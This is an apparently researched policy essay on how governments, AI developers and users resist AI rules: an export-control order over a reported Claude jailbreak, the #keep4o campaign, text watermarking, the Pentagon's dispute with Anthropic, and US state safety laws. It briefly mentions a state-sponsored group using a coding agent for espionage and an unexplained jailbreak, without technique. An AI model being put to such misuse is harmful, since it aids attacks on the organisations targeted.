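If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, an attacker could have used it that evening, long before any public consultation could finish. The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and so had little reason to invent a flaw. The fear was also plausible, because Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to spy on roughly 30 organisations.

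Officials could also defend the secrecy on the grounds that a detailed public explanation might have taught others the technique. They had few alternatives. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that, without legislation, the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions".

The case for acting first can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the shutdown does 1 unit of harm and a serious cyberattack does 100. If the shutdown is certain to prevent the attack, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. But if nine in ten attackers could use a different model, the chance has to be above 10%. The government's case therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things is true, and officials had little time to check it on 12 June.

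Urgency is a weaker excuse for what came next, because within a few days the department could have given Anthropic a written account of the danger or replaced the ban on all foreigners with a narrower one. Rozenshtein also reports that the government did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If the danger was that serious, it is hard to see why only Anthropic's models needed controlling.

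### The six questions applied to the order

| Question | Answer for the order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Does the power's purpose cover the new use? | Partly. Export controls protect national security, but the government had never used them to control access to a running AI model |
| Did someone entitled to do so freshly authorise it? | No. The House had passed a bill on remote access, but it had not become law |
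| Is it proportionate to a stated risk? | Doubtful. It covered foreigners from every country, and Anthropic disputed that the models added to the risk |
| Did the authority give reasons? | Barely. The letter cited national security without specific details |
| Can the governed contest it? | Only after losing access. Anthropic could negotiate and customers could sue |
| Does it expire or face review? | Officials reviewed it within weeks, but they controlled the timing |

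The order looks like scope creep because it extended an old power to a new use without fresh authorisation. A court might have disagreed if it accepted that access to a model can be an export. The ban on all foreigners would still seem like overreach, since the stated concern was hostile users and most of the people it excluded were not hostile. An order based on users' location would have been easier to comply with, though users can disguise their location.

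The GPT-5.6 request is harder to assess because it was made without any claim of legal power. When a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a court to overturn, and the businesses left off the list have no decision to appeal.

### Did scope or manner cause the resistance?

The best evidence that it matters how a government uses its power over AI comes from Anthropic. In its protest, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power earlier that month. Anthropic therefore accepted the power in principle but objected to how the government had used it. This evidence is limited, though, because it is easy to support a law that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic also thought that officials had the facts wrong.

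The executives' complaint is weaker evidence. Biden's 2023 order could not block a model, whereas the June order took a product away from its users within hours. Even executives who cared only about cost had good reason to prefer Biden's order. Altman's objection isn't purely about procedure either. He accepted testing but disliked officials choosing customers, and he might dislike that just as much if Congress authorised it after long hearings.

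The treatment of GPT-5.6 is a rough comparison. The government was at least as informal with OpenAI as with Anthropic, but OpenAI's public reaction was milder. OpenAI had to delay a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people were already using. This suggests that a company's reaction depends on how much it loses as well as on how the government acts. But OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

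It is also unclear whether resistance ended the order. The government may have given way to complaints from customers and allies. It may have worried, as Rozenshtein suggests, that a long ban would weaken confidence in the American AI industry. Or it may have got what it wanted, since Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and promised to cooperate. Anthropic also had a reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

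The order lasted only eighteen days, but some of its effects remain. Anthropic's commitments apply to future models, and the department kept the power to reimpose the controls. Tech Policy Press calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime". The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations reports that lawmakers and regulators are still considering export controls and licensing for advanced models. If Congress passes a licensing law and an agency uses it to withdraw a popular model, the developer's reaction would be a better test of whether authorisation makes a burdensome control easier to accept.

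## Developers' control over users and customers

AI companies pick their own customers, although Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". The companies have six main tools for controlling users, and no legislature has to approve how they use them.

| Tool | What the developer does | How a user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbids some purposes in the contract, and closes accounts that break it | By reading the terms, or when the account closes |
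| Refusal | Trains the model to decline, or blocks the request with a classifier | At once |
| Age or identity check | Estimates a user's age, or asks for proof of it | At once if the developer asks for a document, perhaps never if it only estimates |
| Routing | Passes a message to a different model from the one the user chose | Often only from a change in the answers |
| Retirement | Withdraws a model | From an announcement, or when the model has gone |
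| Marks in output | Hides a pattern in the text or a file | Not without a detector |

Someone who gets a refusal can complain immediately, while routing can affect many conversations before anyone notices. Developers also combine these tools. For example, OpenAI uses people's behaviour to estimate whether they are under 18, gives those it judges to be minors a more restricted ChatGPT, and lets adults it has misjudged prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

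### Who gave developers the right?

The usual defence of this power is that users agreed to it. They accept the terms when they open an account, and they can leave at any time. Even Beetham, who holds the powerful to demanding standards, counts signing a contract as an expression of consent. The developer is also responsible for what it sells, so it has good reason to limit how people use its product.

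This consent is weak, though, because users can't negotiate the terms and the developer can usually change them later. Leaving is also harder for someone who has spent a year learning how a model behaves. And some of the people affected never agreed to any terms, such as a student whose teacher runs an essay through a watermark detector.

Abiri argues that developers' power has grown beyond what their contracts with users can justify. The leading developers write rules that shape what people around the world can say and find out, so people judge them by the standards they apply to public authorities. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argued in 2016 that a company can adopt fair procedures but still can't claim that its authority comes from the consent of the governed. A right of appeal might make it fairer to ban a user from a chatbot, but it doesn't justify letting the company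 decide which questions about medicine or weapons the chatbot will answer.

Meta's Oversight Board is the best test of whether a company can make up for this by copying public institutions. The board began hearing cases in 2020 and works much like a court. It takes appeals from users of Facebook and Instagram, publishes reasoned decisions, and can order Meta to restore or remove a post. In January 2021 Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely. That May the board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules didn't provide for indefinite penalties, and the company changed the suspension to two years.

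The board's power over policy is much weaker, because Meta can ignore its recommendations. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board could only complain, three months later, that Meta had acted hastily. Abiri concludes that such a board can help to justify how a company moderates speech, but not the company's having so much power over speech. The board didn't satisfy governments either. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which gives users a legal right to reasons for moderation decisions and to a complaints procedure.

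An AI developer could set up a similar board to review closed accounts and mistaken age checks. But retiring a model or marking all of its output is a policy decision, and a developer that followed Meta's example would keep such decisions for itself.

Anthropic calls its principles for Claude a constitution, a term borrowed from government. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should give most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build on Claude, then to users, although businesses may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes settle the matter. Anthropic bases this authority on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for Claude, and not on any special wisdom. Someone who steals the model is not a legitimate overseer, and nor is an employee who trains it without authorisation.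 In such cases Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive anyone or resist being shut down. Under the constitution, whether someone's power is legitimate depends on whether they gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Anthropic does better on openness than on accountability, since it publishes the document but users can't vote the company out or appeal to an outside body about its contents.

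### GPT-4o and the #keep4o campaign

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. Within days, Altman acknowledged them and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. In about 13% of them, the writer described GPT-4o as part of their work, and in about 27%, as something like a companion. One person said that losing it without notice was a "huge blow" to their creative business. Another wrote that they wished they could have said goodbye.

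The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered all languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, or about ten each. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so fewer than one in 100,000 posted. But OpenAI could also see cancellations and private complaints, which researchers can't, and those may have persuaded it.

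Some of the anger was about losing choice, not just losing the model. Lai found that 16 of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Posts with those words were no more likely to express grief. This resembles control aversion, although 31 posts is a very small sample, and calling a change "forced" is already close to complaining about rights.

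A month later, on 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced the clearest safety measure, a router that would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Wu classed 7.9% of the posts with interpretable text as mainly about changes such as routing and safety mechanisms. Wu's chronology, which runs to the spring of 2026, records no reversal of the measure.

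OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though this understates demand because free users no longer had the option. The August protest had kept the model available for about six more months. This time, posting reached its highest level of the whole period, but OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

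Users had no warning in August and two weeks' notice in February, yet the February protests were no quieter. This counts somewhat against the idea that people mostly mind how a company takes something away. But the protests may also have stayed loud because the campaign had had six months to organise and this loss looked permanent.

OpenAI also had a safety reason to move people off GPT-4o, because it said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, fierce protest could be a sign that users needed the measure. But a company could dismiss any complaint that way, so it would need evidence of harm other than the protest itself.

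### Anthropic's watermark

Anthropic introduced its watermark in response to a law, unlike OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make synthetic content identifiable by technical means, as Canakci (2026) explains in *Anthropic to embed hidden watermarks in Claude AI content*. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026). Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply. It then announced that Claude models launched on or after 2 August would mark their text worldwide, and that it would add marks to older models.

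A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several likely ones. A watermark makes the model slightly more likely to choose words selected using a secret key. Someone with the key can check whether a text contains more of these words than chance would produce, as Masnick (2026) describes in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*.

In a much simplified version, suppose the key favours half of all words. Ordinary text then contains 50% favoured words, and marked text contains, say, 60%. The last column gives the chance that an unmarked text contains at least as many favoured words as a typical marked text.

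| Length of text | Favoured words if unmarked | Favoured words if marked | Chance of mistaking unmarked text for marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 25 | 30 | About 10% |
| 200 words | 100 | 120 | About 0.3% |
| 1,000 words | 500 | 600 | Practically none |

With these invented figures, a detector could judge an essay but not a short message. Heavy editing also weakens the mark, and code leaves fewer interchangeable words to choose between. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic To Watermark Text And Files Generated By Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic cautions that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed a text, not who wrote it.

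Writers who use Claude only to proofread objected that their own prose could carry a mark meant for AI writing. Masnick has no sympathy for people who are angry because they can no longer cheat, but he worries that others will use a detector to accuse anyone who has used an AI tool at all.

Masnick also claims that Anthropic went further than the EU required. The code doesn't require marks on text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked, but Anthropic marks that too. The company applied the marks worldwide, saying it has no durable way to limit them to users covered by EU law. Masnick finds this hard to believe because websites often restrict features by location.

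His point about editing is the better one, although he concedes that separating written text from edited text would be complicated. The worldwide marks are easier to defend, because the AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it. Marks limited to European users would miss an article that someone generates in Texas and publishes in Paris.

It isn't clear how many people objected. Masnick cites a Business Insider report of users cancelling their subscriptions, but neither he nor IBTimes UK gives a number. Anthropic responded by explaining how the watermark works, and was still defending it in late August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by then experts had rejected the claim that watermarks make AI writing worse.

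Elected European legislators had authorised the basic duty, which is much of what Abiri asks for. But Claude's users experienced it as Anthropic's decision, and the Americans among them had no vote on EU law. OpenAI signed the same code but has held off marking ChatGPT's text, citing false positives and competitive risk, which makes the watermark look even more like Anthropic's own choice. A law can't do much for a company's legitimacy among users who don't know about the law or don't regard it as theirs.

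### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's most powerful opponent has been a customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

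The talks failed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government had normally reserved that designation for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

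The Pentagon holds that a private company can't make policy for the US government, as Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *US judge rules Trump administration’s blacklisting of Anthropic illegal*. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) adds that the Pentagon wanted to be free to use any technology it acquires for all lawful purposes. On this view, Congress, the courts and an elected president already decide what soldiers and spies may do, and a supplier that adds its own rules has a veto without being elected. Those rules could also stop the software from carrying out a commander's order in the middle of an operation.

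Anthropic argues that Claude isn't ready for safe use in either of the two roles, and that a government that wants the product has to accept those limits. The court set out this argument in March, in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. A developer is well placed to know where its model is unreliable. It can also argue that selling a product doesn't oblige it to help with everything the law allows.

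The two sides disagree about what the limits are. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's court filing mentions only the two bans.

The Pentagon had issued its designation under two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

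| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude's restrictions would block military tasks |
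| Latest step | The judge made her earlier block on the designation permanent | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the designation rested entirely on a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the memorandum assumed Anthropic could still access its models after the military had installed them, a claim the government later abandoned. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic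 Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

The appeals court majority noted that Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, and held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't a supply-chain risk under the statute, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

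The majority's reasoning could reach well beyond Anthropic, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover any government contractor. The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

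The Pentagon is making much the same argument as Abiri and Van Loo, that nobody elected Anthropic. Anthropic's limits bound only customers who chose to buy Claude, and the Pentagon was free to buy something else. An election gives a government authority over its army, but doesn't oblige every company to sell to the army on the government's terms. The argument would be strong against a company that tried to set surveillance policy for the whole country. It would also gain force if the few companies with leading models all refused the same use, because their combined refusal would work like a national policy.

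The designation went well beyond ordinary opposition, so it was closer to backlash than anything the #keep4o campaign did. Anthropic has still kept both bans.

### When protest works, and what leaving does

Resistance reversed only one of these measures, OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o, and that reversal lasted only about six months. OpenAI could easily undo the removal because it still had the model. The other measures would have been harder to drop because OpenAI introduced the router to protect distressed users, removing the watermark risked EU fines, and Anthropic had defended its military limits in public and in court. These few well-known disputes aren't enough to establish how often developers give way. Companies may also quietly adjust a refusal or an age check after complaints that never reach the press.

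The defence of private authority depends on people being able to leave, but the #keep4o campaigners mostly stayed and argued. Wu found that only 2.3% of the interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives, while 28% of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that nothing equivalent existed. Lai suggests that people who think of a companion as inseparable from one company's model can't imagine moving it elsewhere. The hashtag is a biased sample, though, because people who had happily switched to a competitor had little reason to keep posting under it. After the June export-control order, most of the work that Hua could trace also stayed with Anthropic, moving to another of its models.

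When people do leave, a small drop in the developer's sales can accompany a large loss of protection, because those with the strongest motive to leave are often the people the safeguard targets. Suppose 1,000 students use a chatbot with a watermark, and 100 of them pass off its essays as their own. If 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 switch to an unmarked chatbot, the developer loses 10.5% of its users, but the watermark now covers only 40 of the 100 students it was most useful for catching.

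Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons will also stop restricting the Pentagon if it replaces Claude with a model whose supplier sets no such limits. The Pentagon has been slow to leave, and the military reportedly kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Its departure has also put little visible pressure on the company. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

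A developer that wants to keep a safeguard therefore benefits when its competitors adopt the same one, and a law can require them to. Article 50's marking requirement leaves people fewer unmarked chatbots to switch to, though ChatGPT's text was still unmarked weeks after the requirement took effect.

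## What resistance has done to AI safety rules since 2023

A law can make every developer adopt the same safeguard only if the law survives. Since 2023, governors and legislators have vetoed, rewritten or postponed several AI safety rules and left others almost untouched. The table shows where twelve measures stood in early December 2026. The first nine are safety rules, the next two are federal attempts to override state laws, and the last is a company's own promise.

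| Measure | Scope | How adopted | Who resisted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Largest models: safeguards, ability to shut down, a state board | Bill passed by the legislature | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Chamber of Commerce | Lost (vetoed) |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Largest models: published safety plans, incident reports | Statute, after an expert report | Developers, who won changes before it passed | Kept |
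| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Anyone building or using "high-risk" AI | Statute, signed "with reservations" | Trade groups, xAI, Justice Department, the governor | Delayed, then replaced |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Largest models: similar to SB 53, with faster reports | Statute, rewritten at the governor's request | AI industry, the governor | Narrowed |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Largest models: similar to SB 53, plus outside audits | Statute | Nobody in the final House vote | Kept |
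| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Largest models: similar to SB 53 | Bill, never passed | White House | Lost |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Broad | Statute | A technology trade group | Kept |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (2024) | Many uses in many industries | EU legislation | European companies | Delayed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties (2024) | Makers of general-purpose models | EU legislation | European companies | Kept |
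| Federal moratorium (2025) | State AI laws, for ten years | Clause in a budget bill | States, senators of both parties | Lost |
| Executive order on state laws (2025) | State AI laws judged "onerous" | Presidential order | State lawmakers, privacy groups | Kept |
| Anthropic's pause pledge (2023) | Anthropic | Company policy | No organised opponents | Dropped |

"Kept" means only that nobody has cut the measure back so far. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, so it is too early to say how they will fare once companies have to obey them.

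### California's second attempt

SB 1047 would have required developers of large models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have required developers to be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

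Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He did not claim that the state lacked the authority to act. He objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in risky settings, and that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI can do.

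A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models and ignores where they are used. So model size can't have been his decisive objection. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't believe Newsom found the bill too narrow, and noted that the governor had faced heavy lobbying. Mowshowitz regretted the veto, but SB 53 supports his doubt about Newsom's reason for it.

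The change was in how much the law demanded. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), large developers must publish a framework explaining how they apply recognised safety standards. Companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the law protects whistleblowers. SB 53 creates no new board and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

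California also changed how it made the law. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the question, and SB 53 drew on their report. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the tumultuous year of negotiations that followed. SB 53 may have succeeded because its duties were lighter, as the overreach view suggests, or because of the report and the negotiations, as the authorisation view suggests. Because California changed the duties and the process at the same time, comparing the two bills can't show which mattered more.

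### New York and Illinois build on California's text

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was stronger than California's SB 53 and would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). After a stalemate, the bill's sponsors accepted California's text as the base and won back some of their own terms. The final law dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models, but developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee them.

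The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It changed the test for which companies count as large from spending on computing to annual revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. Popular Information, however, described the legislature's original test as one of revenue. Route Fifty points out that the final law's revenue test can exempt start-ups with billions in investment but few sales, as well as Chinese developers, whose revenue is generally lower.

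In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul said she wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Matching laws make compliance easier, but developers had already won concessions in California's text, and New York adopted them by copying it.

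Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which is the first American law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's House passed it unanimously (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must pay an outside auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

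The best evidence so far for Amodei's advice to start with limited rules is that other states have gone further than California's modest law. Just over nine months after it passed, one state had set a shorter reporting deadline and another had required audits. But no state has restored the shutdown duty from SB 1047 or the release ban from the first RAISE Act, and no one can know whether other states would have copied SB 1047 if Newsom had signed it.

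A bill in Utah shows that modest terms don't guarantee passage. HB 286 used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and also would have required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It would have done more for children than SB 53, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

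The duties in HB 286 were close to those that had passed in California, so their breadth is a poor explanation for the bill's failure. A letter from a Republican White House probably carried more weight with Utah's Republican Senate than it would have in Sacramento. The letter didn't stop the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, from beating a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

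### Colorado repeals a law before it starts

Colorado's 2024 act covered far more organisations than these laws do. It aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters like jobs, loans and health care, and it applied to businesses that used the systems as well as companies that built them. Some trade groups asked Governor Jared Polis to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He signed it but asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, as Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports.

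In August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, Alston & Bird notes. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the federal Justice Department joined in. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and a magistrate judge put that agreement into an order on 27 April. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, so the original act never took effect.

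According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the replacement for Colorado's AI Act no longer requires businesses to assess the impact of high-risk systems or run a risk-management programme. Instead, a business must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them. If it refuses someone a loan, for example, it must explain why within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. People can therefore contest a decision, as Abiri recommends, but businesses have fewer duties to prevent bad decisions.

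Of the nine safety rules, this one fits the overreach view best. It was broad, the governor called it too complex, and almost every legislator voted to replace it. But the opposition to it is closer to the organised-interests view, because the recorded opponents were businesses, trade groups and officials, and there is no sign that the people the act protected wanted it repealed.

Polis had asked for changes in 2024, and the legislature had postponed the act before President Trump's order against state AI laws, as LexBlog points out, so federal pressure didn't start the rewrite. But the lawsuit may have affected the content of the new law, which omits a provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

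### Europe delays one set of duties and keeps another

The EU's AI Act also has broad rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the rules for most high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

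In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The European Commission refused. That November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties after all, because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply weren't ready. It left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which had started in August 2025, a few weeks after the Commission published a code of practice for them.

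The companies asked for both delays and got only the one for rules that still lacked guidance. That suggests the lack of standards mattered more than the lobbying. But the duties that weren't delayed, those on general-purpose models, also bind far fewer companies, and that could explain the difference too.

The Omnibus was partly a retreat, but it also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026.

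### States resist federal control

In the fight over pre-emption, the states are the ones being governed, because Congress could cancel most of what California, New York and Illinois have done on AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost.

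The resistance was nonetheless broad. Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, including Colorado's, although Governor Polis supported it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a privacy group that also campaigned against the moratorium. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks the coalition easily agreed on what it didn't want but will find it harder to agree on what it does want.

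President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws. It also denied certain federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, replied that a president can't eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois and Connecticut passed their laws the following year.

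Later proposals asked the states to give up less:

- **March 2026.** The White House published a framework for Congress that still sought a national standard but left states in charge of matters such as zoning and their own purchases of AI. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, welcomed the change but thought the fight for federal control was already lost.
- **June 2026.** A draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House would have displaced state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.
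- **July 2026.** The same two members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports.
- **November 2026.** Trahan, the Democrat, published an outline under which the federal rules would be a minimum, and stricter state laws would stand.

The authorisation view can be tested by asking whether the states objected to federal control itself or to how the government imposed it. Butler complained that the order exceeded the president's power. But state officials also fought the moratorium and the June draft, which would have been Acts of Congress, and Congress has clear authority to override state law in many areas. Proper authorisation didn't make them accept federal control. They stood to lose power of their own, which brings this dispute closer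 to SoRelle's idea of backlash than most fights over AI rules, although the states relied on ordinary means such as letters and votes.

State officials accept some federal control. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress for a framework in which the federal government oversees national and international risks and states govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, proposes a similar division but opposes a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

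The industry's best argument is that state laws can conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gives the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He says the cost falls hardest on small businesses. These objections are much stronger against the patchwork of chatbot laws than against the laws on the most advanced models, which exempt small companies from their heaviest duties and have been converging on the same text.

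### A pledge that weakened without a regulator

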